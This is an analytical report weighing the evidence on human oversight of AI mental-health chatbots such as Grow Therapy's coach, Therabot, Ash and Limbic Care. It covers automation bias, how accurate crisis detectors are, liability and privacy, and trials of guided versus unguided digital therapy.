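Scult and colleagues argue that asking clinicians to check every message could make care less safe. They cite research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, which found that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive for more than 30 minutes. As an AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and looking for them becomes duller.

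This argument is convincing for an employee who reads hundreds of strangers' chats in a row, but weaker for a therapist who reads three transcripts from a client they will see that afternoon. The therapist can reread a transcript and has reasons to be interested besides catching errors. Reading every message would also be very expensive for a company like Grow, whose employees are making the argument.

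A related problem is automation bias, which means accepting a computer's advice without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot to attend to.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer medical questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the help was worthwhile overall.

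When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it if they thought the AI's sources supported its advice. Only 8 of 23 kept their answer in that case, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought the sources didn't support the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice also made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

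These experiments tested doctors answering medical questions, not therapists reading a client's chats. The closest parallel in Grow Therapy's system is the summary, a dashboard of themes and flagged concerns that the company suggests therapists look at to prepare for a session. A therapist with five minutes to spare may see "family tension" and no warning, reasonably decide not to open the conversation, and so miss anything important that the software overlooked.

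For this reason, I doubt one of the advantages that Scult and colleagues claim for human-on-the-loop oversight, namely that it reduces automation bias.

Reviewers have less to read if they see only the conversations the software flags, but they then depend on it to flag the right ones. The main protection against missed dangers is the random sample of unflagged conversations, which has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations contain a serious danger, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no such danger. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours.

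### How many alerts would be real?

Alerts save the therapist most of the reading, but the detector that sends them makes errors. Its accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe conversations it doesn't flag.

If 1% of 10,000 conversations involve a serious risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe conversations, which makes 495 false alarms. The therapists get 585 alerts, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are real. Even a reasonably accurate detector produces mostly false alarms here, because there are 99 times as many safe conversations as dangerous ones.

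The table compares this detector with a more cautious one and with results from Ash, the open-access app. For *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how the software had rated them. Six (1%) involved suicide or self-harm. A language model used for auditing had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. The last row scales those rates to 10,000 conversations.

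| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts | False alarms | Misses | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| More cautious about raising alerts | 80% | 99% | 80 | 99 | 20 | 45% |
| Ash's auditing model | 100% | 99.2% | 100 | 83 | 0 | 55% |

The Ash result is impressive, but with only six real cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The auditing model also read conversations after the fact, whereas the app used a different detector during the chats, which did worse. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicide or self-harm that the live detector had missed, while 456 others had been flagged by both the live detector and the auditing model. The live detector therefore caught about 85% of the total if all 456 were genuine, and 74% if only half were.

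In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash gave the user a crisis line or similar help. But if a tethered tool missed the same cases, the therapist would get no alert. One Ash user had described a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the live detector didn't flag it. A therapist who had learned the code might have understood at once, if they had read the message. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, but they published the detector's misses, which makes their figures more useful than Grow's 99%.

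False alarms do more damage in a system like Grow's than in one that only displays a phone number, because each serious alert turns coach off until the therapist responds. A client having a panic attack on Friday evening could lose the tool for the whole weekend because of a false alarm, and may choose their words more carefully next time. After several false alarms about the same client, the therapist may take longer to open the next alert. Raising the threshold would reduce both problems, but it can double the number of misses, as the second row of the table shows.

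### Who is responsible, and who pays?

Grow's therapists are independent contractors, and the company's consultation form states that they "retain full responsibility" for clinical decisions, including those about safety. The form doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame for a missed alert.

Who gets blamed would probably depend on what went wrong. If the software never raised an alert, a client's family might blame the company's detector. Their lawyer might also ask why the therapist hadn't opened a transcript that had been available for a week. A therapist who left an alert unopened would be in a harder position. One who read it and restored coach too early would have to defend a clinical judgement, much as therapists already do when they decide not to send a patient to hospital.

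Access to every message may therefore leave a therapist worse off than no access, if others assume the therapist read them all. Grow lets a cautious therapist avoid this problem by turning coach off for all clients, but those clients may then use an unsupervised tool instead.

Payment creates a similar incentive. Therapists in private practice are generally paid for sessions, so time spent on transcripts between sessions is often unpaid. Medicare's payment codes for managing digital mental health treatment cover certain FDA-authorised devices, and coach isn't one of them. Clients pay nothing extra for coach either. Unless Grow or an insurer pays for this time, a therapist who reads transcripts carefully earns less per hour than one who doesn't.

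Alan could supervise Mo more easily than a therapist could supervise coach, because Alan's doctors were already on duty to answer members' questions by chat. When Mo took over part of a conversation, a doctor could check its messages instead of typing. A therapist's clients use coach mostly when the therapist is with someone else, at home or asleep. Supervising coach as closely as Alan supervised Mo would mean paying clinicians to work shifts, and most of them wouldn't know the client.

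### Who else can read the conversations?

According to the launch announcement, clients use coach to put feelings into words, particularly when they aren't ready to raise a subject with their therapist. The therapist can read what they write unless they have switched to private mode. Some clients may be glad that the therapist finds out without their having to say it aloud, but others may not realise that the therapist can see it, or may remember only after sending the message.

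Therapists have mixed feelings about such tools. Those in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026) liked being able to adapt a tool to a client but worried about what would happen to the client's data. They wanted the information to come from the client, not from an AI's guesses, and some feared that inexperienced colleagues would rely too much on the AI's interpretations. Therapists interviewed for *Relational Mediators* (2025) also discussed consent, misuse of data and responsibility in a crisis.

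Patients in the AMIE study rated most aspects of their conversations with the system highly, but they were less sure that it would keep their information confidential. They already attended the clinic where the study took place, so a familiar institution doesn't remove the worry.

People other than the therapist may also read a client's messages. Grow tells clients that a small trained team may look at messages on rare occasions. Scult and colleagues describe a continuing programme in which clinicians review flagged, long and randomly selected conversations. Both statements can be true if the team reads only a small share of the total, but a client who is told "rare occasions" might not expect a continuing programme of review.

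Courts may also be able to obtain the conversations. Frederic Reamer, a retired professor of social work who has served as an expert witness in cases involving AI, told ClearHealthCosts that lawyers can subpoena exchanges with an AI platform and that a judge can order the company to reveal whose they are. American law generally shields what a client tells a therapist from disclosure in court, and as far as Reamer knows, that protection applies to a relationship between two humans. He isn't a lawyer and was speaking about AI platforms in general, so his remarks don't establish whether a court would treat a chat with coach as part of the client's therapy.

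Coach has a privacy advantage over many consumer apps because Grow stores its messages under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Reamer believes many AI platforms fall outside that law. But Coach's chat logs preserve every word the client types, which is far more than most therapists write down. Many therapists keep their notes short, partly because a court might ask for them. Grow doesn't automatically add the logs to the medical record, but anything a therapist copies into their notes becomes part of that record and can remain there after the chat is deleted.

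## Does human support make digital mental health treatment better or safer?

Most of the evidence on human support comes from digital treatments that resemble an online course more than a conversation. The Sadness program, an Australian course for people with depression, is typical. *Internet Treatment for Depression* (Titov, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) describes a course of six lessons with homework. Each lesson includes an illustrated story about a woman who learns to manage her depression with a psychologist's help, and automatic emails remind people who fall behind. Everyone reads the same lessons, so the course can't endorse a user's delusion or improvise advice about medication.

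Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of such courses, with and without a person helping.

### Guided against unguided treatment

Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) published the most detailed analysis for depression, *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They asked the teams behind 42 trials for each participant's scores, received data from 39 of the trials, and analysed 8,107 people. With individual scores, they could examine who benefits most from support, which is hard to do with published averages.

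Guidance here means help from a professional or a trained layperson with the content of the treatment. People in unguided treatment could still get automatic messages and technical help.

Only five of the trials compared guided and unguided treatment directly. Most of the others compared one or the other with a waiting list or usual care. A network meta-analysis combines both kinds of evidence. If guided treatment beats a waiting list by 3 points in some trials, and unguided treatment beats one by 2 points in others, that suggests guidance adds about 1 point. This indirect evidence is weaker because the two sets of trials may differ in other ways.

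The table gives the results on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire, at the end of treatment.

| Comparison | Advantage of the first, in PHQ-9 points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guided against unguided | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Guided against usual care | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Unguided against usual care | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Guided against a waiting list | 3.3 | 2.6 to 3.9 |
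| Unguided against a waiting list | 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |

Guidance therefore helps a little. The final scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so a gain of 0.8 points is an effect size of about 0.15. Symptoms fell by at least half in 48% of people with guidance and 37% of people without it, which looks like a bigger difference. If guidance caused that whole gap, one more person would improve that much for about every nine who received it.

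The benefit of guidance depended on how depressed people were at the start. For people with mild symptoms (5 to 9 points), guidance made little or no difference on average, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. It helped people with moderate depression, and helped more as severity rose. Among people who started with 15 to 19 points, symptoms fell by half or more in 55% of those with guidance and 40% of those without. A rule requiring human support is therefore easier to justify for severe depression than for mild.

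The advantage also seems to fade. Karyotaki and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between guided and unguided treatment six and twelve months after people entered the trials. Only eight trials had data at each point, but they were large. Guidance may mainly help people get better sooner. Alternatively, some people who did badly without it may have found other treatment in the meantime, which would hide a lasting difference.

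Results from individual trials are mixed but broadly consistent with this. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* reviewed five trials that directly compared guided and unguided treatment. In one, guidance improved depression at 4 months but not at 12. In another, a psychotherapist's guidance made no significant difference to depression. In a third, phone or email guidance made people more likely to finish the programme but did not improve their anxiety.

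A 2025 trial, *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, compared guided and unguided versions of a short treatment with a waiting list. Both greatly reduced anxiety within five weeks. Only the guided version also reduced insomnia and depression compared with the waiting list, which may mean that support extends the benefit to more symptoms. But comparing each version with a waiting list gives weaker evidence about the effect of support than comparing the two versions directly.

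### Finishing the programme

Support has a clearer effect on how much of a programme people complete. In the trials Karyotaki and colleagues analysed, people with guidance completed 76% of the sessions on average, compared with 54% for people without it. Yet the share who dropped out of the study was similar, at 25% with guidance and 29% without. Someone can abandon the lessons and still fill in the final questionnaire, so a low dropout rate doesn't mean people used the treatment.

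Symptoms differed only slightly despite the large difference in sessions completed. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the first few lessons. Some people may also stop because they already feel better, in which case a supporter who persuades them to finish would help them little.

*Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* summarises an older review, which found that 72% of people completed programmes with a therapist's guidance, 65% with only administrative support, and 26% with no support. These figures come from different trials, so the groups may not be comparable. Still, a therapist's guidance seemed to raise completion only slightly more than support from staff who simply kept people on track.

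Newer reviews don't change these findings much. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025) found average effect sizes of 0.62 for depression and 0.80 to 1.18 for various anxiety disorders. This confirms that digital treatments can work, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from human support. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) found almost the same dropout in guided and unguided self-help across 11 comparisons.

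*New Insights and Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Health Anxiety* (2026) reports that all the guided treatments it reviewed reduced health anxiety, except in one small single-case study. Results for unguided treatments were more mixed. But some unguided treatments lasted only minutes or a week, while guided ones could run for 12 weeks, so guidance may not be the reason for the difference.

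"Guided" also covers very different levels of support, from help with a password to a therapist's detailed feedback, and many of these levels seem to produce similar results. The level appears to matter less when people have spoken to someone before they start, for instance in a phone assessment. If so, one good conversation at the beginning might provide part of the benefit of weekly contact and would be much easier to offer to people who have no therapist.

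### Blended treatment against usual care

*Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression* (Riper, Kleiboer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of E-COMPARED, the largest trial of blended care. The trial enrolled 835 adults with major depression in nine European countries in 2015 and 2016, so the software is about a decade old.

Patients in the blended group alternated therapy sessions of 45 to 60 minutes with online modules, and used a phone to answer short questions about their mood. The therapist read their online homework and sent them messages. The other group got usual care, which in most of the countries was face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. In Germany, Sweden and part of Spain, it was care from a general practitioner, which could mean medication, a referral or waiting to see what happened.

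The researchers aimed to show that blended treatment was not meaningfully worse, which they defined in advance as a disadvantage of no more than 0.20 in effect size, or about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. The blended group was 1.0 point better at six months, and the groups were level at twelve. Even the least favourable plausible result at twelve months was within that limit.

That twelve-month result is fragile, though. When Riper and colleagues left out Germany, they could no longer rule out that blended treatment was worse by more than their limit. Usual care in Germany came from general practitioners, so blended treatment may have had an easier comparison there than in countries where the other group saw a therapist. A third of the patients had also dropped out of the study by then.

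Patients' hopes may have helped too. Before they knew their group, 56% wanted blended treatment and 16% wanted usual care, so many people in the usual-care group were probably disappointed. Patients in the blended group later rated their relationship with their therapist higher than patients in usual care did, but therapists rated the relationship higher in usual care.

Smaller trials have mostly found blended and face-to-face treatment about equally good. In one, therapy with added online modules did better than therapy alone. The large German trial PsyTOM gave therapists much more freedom in how they used the software and found no extra improvement.

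### Does blended care save clinicians' time?

Some hope that blended care could let therapists treat more people. The E-COMPARED treatment plans suggest it would save them a fairly modest amount of time. Dutch patients were due to have ten sessions and ten online modules over 20 weeks. Ten sessions take a therapist 7.5 to 10 hours, and reviewing online work for about 15 minutes a week adds another 5. If the modules replaced ten more sessions, the therapist would save 2.5 to 5 hours per patient, or a sixth to a quarter of the time.

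The plan implies that blended treatment takes less therapist time, but Riper and colleagues didn't measure therapists' hours. They expected the time saved to cut costs, and found no saving. Health care over the year cost €4,159 per patient in the blended group and €3,845 in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. PsyTOM didn't reduce the number of face-to-face sessions. Some other trials did find lower costs, mainly because therapists spent less time with patients.

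Software saves time only if the clinic uses it to replace something it already does. A tool such as Grow Therapy's coach, which clients use between normal sessions, may help them but gives the therapist more to read. It would free time for other patients only if clients then needed fewer sessions.

Blended trials are also weak evidence for a therapist requirement, because most patients in both groups had a clinician. The trials show that software can take over part of a treatment without making it worse, but they can't show what would happen without a clinician.

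### Digital treatment for psychosis

Some of the best-known digital treatments for psychosis rely heavily on a therapist. In AVATAR therapy, a person who hears a distressing voice helps design a computer-generated face for it. The therapist then speaks as this avatar and gradually lets the person take control of the conversation. In SlowMo, a therapist uses interactive software during sessions to help people with paranoia notice fast, suspicious thinking and consider other explanations. The patients also practise at home with an app.

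The SlowMo trial compared SlowMo therapy with usual care, and the AVATAR2 trial compared both a short and a longer version of AVATAR therapy with usual care. Neither had a group that used the software alone, so neither can separate the therapist's contribution from the software's. Such a group would hardly be possible for AVATAR therapy, because the therapist supplies what the avatar says.

These treatments show that a diagnosis of psychosis needn't rule out digital treatment. But in both, the therapist takes part in the difficult conversations as they happen, which is far closer supervision than an AI coach gets from a therapist who may read the transcript days later.

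### Does the supporter have to be a clinician?

Much of the evidence for guided treatment comes from trials in which the supporters weren't licensed professionals. Karyotaki and colleagues could classify the supporters in 25 trials. Licensed psychologists or psychotherapists gave the support in five, students or graduates in clinical psychology in 14, and laypeople or paraprofessionals in six. The researchers found no strong evidence that the results depended on which group gave the support.

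In 2009, Titov and colleagues randomly assigned 141 adults with depression to the Sadness program with support from a psychiatrist, the same program with support from a "technician", or a waiting list. The technician managed an anxiety clinic and had no qualifications in health care or counselling. She contacted each person every week by email or phone, encouraged them, and answered questions by pointing them to the lessons, but she wasn't allowed to give clinical advice. The psychiatrist could also set goals, work through problems and answer questions in an online forum.

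The technician and the psychiatrist each spent about an hour on each person over the eight weeks. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 14.2 to 7.6 with the technician and from 14.2 to 7.3 with the psychiatrist, while it barely changed in the waiting-list group. In the technician's group, 80% finished all six lessons on time, compared with 70% in the psychiatrist's. Four months later, the technician's group scored about 2 points better on the PHQ-9 than the psychiatrist's.

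In *Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Robinson, Titov and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with 150 people who had long-lasting, excessive worry, this time with a psychologist as the clinician. The two supported groups again improved about equally. The technician spent 75 minutes per person and the psychologist spent 81. On one of the two main measures, only the psychologist's group had improved further at three months.

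The two follow-ups point in opposite directions, so neither deserves much weight. A bigger problem is that each trial had one technician and one clinician, and the technician was the same woman both times, so the trials compare her with two particular colleagues. She may have been unusually good at encouraging people, and a different clinic manager might do worse.

Leung, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, found only one trial beyond these two, a small one on obsessive compulsive disorder. Across all three, clinicians did better by an effect size of 0.08, with a confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.17. That range looks too narrow, because the trials had only 243 people in the relevant groups, which would normally leave a margin of about 0.25 in either direction. Clinicians could be somewhat better, or slightly worse,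 than these trials suggest.

The evidence that lay support is better than no support is a little stronger. Across six trials, Leung and colleagues found that support from non-clinicians improved results over unguided treatment by an effect size of 0.17, which is close to the benefit of guidance for depression in general. Many of the trials had weaknesses, such as missing results for people who dropped out.

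The technician in the Australian trials had regular supervision and backup from clinicians, and was told to report any sign that someone was getting worse. In the depression trial, she raised concerns about four of her 41 participants. The psychiatrist withdrew two of them from the program, with their consent, and referred them elsewhere. So the trials support using a trained layperson who can call on a clinician, but they don't show that the clinician is unnecessary.

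A company could provide tethered access by hiring such supporters itself. A user without a therapist could then have someone who checks in each week and a clinician available if needed. A rule that accepts only the user's own professional would deny that user access.

### Do people get worse without support?

One objection to unguided treatment is that nobody will notice if a patient gets worse. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, measured how often patients get worse, using individual data on 3,805 people from 13 trials. They counted someone as worse only if their depression score rose by more than measurement error could plausibly explain.

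By that standard, 5.8% of people using self-guided treatment got worse, compared with 9.1% of those in control groups, such as waiting lists or usual care. The odds of getting worse were about 38% lower with treatment. Initial severity, age, sex and education did not predict who would get worse. Self-guided treatment seems to have protected more people from getting worse than it harmed, though some individuals may still have got worse because of it.

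Dropouts are the main weakness in this evidence. About 28% of people in self-guided treatment didn't provide final scores, compared with 22% of controls. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that dropouts had fared like similar people who stayed. If people left because they were getting worse, the true rate of deterioration is higher than the estimate.

Dropouts from self-guided treatment could have got worse often enough to erase its advantage, but their rate would have to be nearly three times that of the people who stayed. Among those who stayed and gave final scores, 6.1% got worse. The figure for dropouts would have to be about 17%, assuming that dropouts in the control groups did no worse than the people who stayed in those groups.

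For guided programmes, an earlier analysis of 2,079 people found that 3.6% got worse. The 3.6% and the 5.8% come from different trials with different participants, and nobody was randomly assigned to one set or the other, so the difference doesn't show that support prevents about two cases of deterioration per hundred people. In E-COMPARED, fewer than 5% of patients had got worse at each check, with no significant difference between blended and usual care, but there were too few cases for a reliable comparison.

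A rising depression score is also a limited measure of harm. Trials of this size can easily miss rare events such as suicide attempts, and a depression questionnaire isn't designed to detect a new delusion or growing dependence on the software. Average results can hide the value of support for one person. The two people the psychiatrist withdrew from the Australian trial may have avoided serious harm, but the trial can't show what would have happened if nobody had noticed.

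The researchers also kept out many of the people at greatest risk. Titov and colleagues excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, very severe depression, or near-daily thoughts of death or self-harm. E-COMPARED excluded people at high risk of suicide. The low rates of deterioration therefore apply to people who had passed a safety check, which an open-access tool might not have.

### What the trials leave out

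All these trials varied the support given to people who already had access, so none tested the effect of refusing access. Even if a trial found that guidance doubles a programme's benefit, it wouldn't show that people without guidance are better off with no programme.

For depression, guided treatment beat unguided treatment by 0.8 points, while unguided treatment beat a waiting list by 2.5. If someone who can't get guidance would otherwise just wait, they lose about three times as much benefit by being refused the unguided version as by going without guidance. If they would otherwise get usual care, the refusal loses them about 0.9 points. These figures are averages for structured courses and don't account for rare, serious harms.

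The trials turned people away. Of the 258 people who expressed interest in the Australian depression trial, 141 entered it. The people the researchers excluded saw an on-screen message and got an email encouraging them to talk to their doctor. Nobody reports whether they did, or how they were a few months later. Following them up would have been a small study of how a restriction affects the people it excludes.

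Both Australian trials excluded people who were currently having cognitive behavioural therapy, and E-COMPARED excluded people already in psychological treatment for depression. A rule like Grow Therapy's excludes people who are not in therapy, so some of the best evidence on these programmes comes from people who could not use them under such a rule.

People can also have a therapist without getting guidance on the tool they use. The technician contacted people every week about the program and knew which lesson they had reached. A therapist whose client uses an AI tool may never mention it. That client meets the requirement but may get less help with the tool than people in the trials got from a clinic manager.

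### From fixed lessons to free conversation

Some of these findings probably apply to AI tools as well. People are more likely to practise a difficult skill if they know someone will ask about it next week, whether they learned it from a lesson or a chatbot. People with severe symptoms may also need human support more than people with mild ones.

Human support's effect on completion may matter less for chatbots than for courses. People drop out of unguided courses because they get bored or discouraged, and a supporter brings them back. With a chatbot, the worry is often that people use it too much. A supporter would sometimes need to encourage them to stop, and the course trials don't show whether a weekly email can do that.

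Human support could add more or less to treatment when a language model replaces a fixed course. A fixed course can't respond to someone who says the homework made them cry, but a human supporter can. A language model can respond too, so if people value that responsiveness, the human may add less. But a model can also give bad advice that no course contains, which gives the human more to correct.

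This also limits what we can conclude from the technician's success. She could refer participants with questions to lessons she knew were sound. Someone supporting users of an AI tool might have to judge whether a reply the AI wrote the night before was safe for that user. A trained layperson could probably still provide the encouragement, but judging the replies may take a clinician.

The deterioration rates are the least safe to apply to chatbots. The 5.8% rate comes from courses that give everyone the same lessons, whereas a chatbot can reinforce one user's delusion and help another user sleep. A developer can also change a chatbot's instructions or underlying model overnight, so even a low rate might describe a version that patients no longer use.

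## What have trials of generative AI therapy shown, with and without clinicians?

In the best-known trial of an AI therapist, staff read every message the AI sent. In some other studies, clinicians led the treatment and the AI helped with homework. In others, people used the AI alone while researchers read their answers to a weekly questionnaire. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to the same generative tool with and without a clinician, so the only way to estimate what supervision adds is to compare studies that also differ in other ways.

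### Therabot

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published their trial of Therabot, a Dartmouth chatbot, in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

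According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total, so staff stepped in roughly once per 1,000 user messages.

That works out at about one intervention for every four users, so a therapist with 20 clients on Therabot could expect around five in two months. Crisis Now reports that the software also had three guardrails for high-risk conversations, and that users could keep talking while it tried to help them through a crisis. Grow Therapy's coach, by contrast, pauses the conversation.

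After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Effect sizes at four weeks were 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Both estimates are large but imprecise, and the true effect on anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.30.

Therabot's advantage of about 3.5 points on the PHQ-9 is close to the 3.3 points by which guided internet courses beat a waiting list, and larger than the 2.5 points for unguided ones. The staff in the background may have helped, a good chatbot may do more than a fixed course, or the trial may have attracted people who were more likely to improve.

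The trial can't separate these explanations, because every Therabot user had staff watching and nobody on the waiting list had either the chatbot or the staff. At most 28 of the 106 users heard from staff about a conversation, so the staff probably had little effect on average symptoms. They may have greatly helped a few people in danger without changing the average much.

About 27% of participants in the Therabot trial were also receiving other treatment, and 17 people had both medication and psychotherapy. Random assignment should have spread these participants fairly evenly between the groups, but their inclusion means the trial didn't test Therabot only on people with no other help. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate their own mood.

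### Ash

A study of Ash, Slingshot AI's open-access app, is closer to the experience of downloading an AI therapist at home. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and its current version includes up to a year of follow-up. Everyone got Ash, so there was no comparison group.

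Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 in ten weeks. The effect sizes, 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety, measure how much the same people changed over time, not how much better they did than a comparison group. They look better than almost any in the research on internet courses, but people often seek help when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway.

The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without the chatbot, while Ash users improved by 5.2 points in ten weeks. The two samples differed, but the comparison suggests that Ash's contribution could be fairly small. Hull and colleagues argue that the gains among Ash users exceed what placebo effects and natural recovery usually produce, though they accept that a study without a control group can't show that Ash caused them.

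Individual results also varied widely around the average. Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to group participants by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed together. In that model, 57.2% of participants were in a non-responding group, 37.1% in an improving group and 5.7% in a rapidly improving group.

After a year, the 185 people who answered had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.4. Only 35% of participants had used Ash at all in the second half of that year. If Ash was responsible for the lasting improvement, most people must have got the benefit early and kept it.

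Clinicians checked Ash's safety system in this study, but they apparently didn't treat anyone. The software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed the user to appropriate help in all 76. They also checked 1,200 random sessions and found no missed crises. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 400 sessions, or about 18 in the whole study.

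Hull and colleagues also say the audit of 20,000 Ash conversations found no missed escalations in conversations about suicide. This seems too generous, because the live detector missed 80 of those conversations, though Ash offered help in nearly all of the 80.

Of the 217 people who gave depression scores at six weeks, five (2.3%) had got worse. The study included only people who completed at least one follow-up, so it left out anyone who got worse and quit before then. It also excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, and the other two hold shares in the company or have received a research grant from it.

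About a quarter of the participants (24.4%) were already in psychotherapy, which allows a crude test of whether having a therapist helped. Therapy patients made up 26.9% of non-responders, 23.4% of the improving group and one of the 17 rapid improvers. There is no sign here that being in therapy made Ash work better, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and people in therapy may have had problems that were harder to treat. Hull and colleagues also don't report how many of the therapists knew about Ash.

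### Limbic Care with and without a therapist

The British company Limbic has tested its app, Limbic Care, both on patients in therapy and on people without a therapist. These tests come closest to comparing the same AI with and without a clinician.

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied 244 patients in online group cognitive behavioural therapy through NHS Talking Therapies, the British health service's programme for anxiety and depression. All of them could attend the same sessions led by a clinician, who also assigned exercises to do at home. Patients could do the exercises by chatting with an app, which then ran on GPT-4, or with ordinary worksheets. 150 patients chose the app, and the other 94 used worksheets.

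App users' recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher, where recovery means going from above to below the programme's cut-offs for depression and anxiety. Their dropout rate was 23 points lower, and they attended about two more sessions each.

But the patients chose their own group. Those keen enough to install an app after the first session may also have been more likely to attend the other sessions and do the homework. Use of the app also fell quickly, and only 29 of the 150 were still doing its exercises in the sixth week, so the app alone is unlikely to have raised recovery by 25 points. Habicht and colleagues, who developed the app, call for a randomised trial.

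*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a generative AI therapy app in people without a clinician. To decide how many participants they needed, the researchers used data from 240 NHS patients. They estimated that patients who used the app improved by only 0.8 points more on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

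The trial randomly assigned 540 Americans who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy to use either the app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, people with the app opened it an average of 9.6 times and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for people with the workbook.

Despite this, the app didn't reduce symptoms more than the workbook. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points in both groups. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, a difference that could be due to chance. As with internet courses, getting people to do more of a programme didn't improve their symptoms much.

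About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a health problem during the trial, whether or not it was related to the product. None of these problems met the definition of a serious adverse event. Researchers read the reports every week and never had to direct anyone to crisis support. However, the trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. And because it had 322 app users, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about 0.9%.

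McFadyen and colleagues suggest that an AI tool may need human supervision to improve symptoms. Their results seem to support this, because the app was associated with better recovery in the NHS study, where every patient had a clinician, and had no advantage in the American trial, where nobody did. But neither study compared people with and without a clinician, so neither measured what the clinician added. The NHS patients were also not randomly assigned, and the app's advantage might have disappeared if they had been. They were more depressed at the start too, with an average PHQ-9 score of 12.6 among app users compared with 9.9 in the American trial.

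### Unpacked

Limbic also makes Unpacked, an AI that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. It is available under an FDA pilot to Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) describes scheduled 20-minute calls and check-ins available at any hour. Limbic's own care provider employs licensed clinicians who review sessions, receive safety alerts during calls and can take over treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, and frail people over 80.

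Patients don't need their own therapist to use Unpacked, because Limbic provides one. This keeps a professional involved without excluding people who don't already have one, though Limbic has to pay the clinicians.

The main published evidence behind Unpacked is a study of 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry. Each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

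Sessions with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models. About three-quarters of the Limbic sessions beat a score that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. In a summary of the study, Limbic calls this the first demonstration that AI can exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance.

The result is impressive as a test of conversation, but the raters judged transcripts, and nobody measured whether the volunteers got better. A good first session with a worried volunteer is weak evidence about how a depressed 75-year-old will be doing after two months of phone calls.

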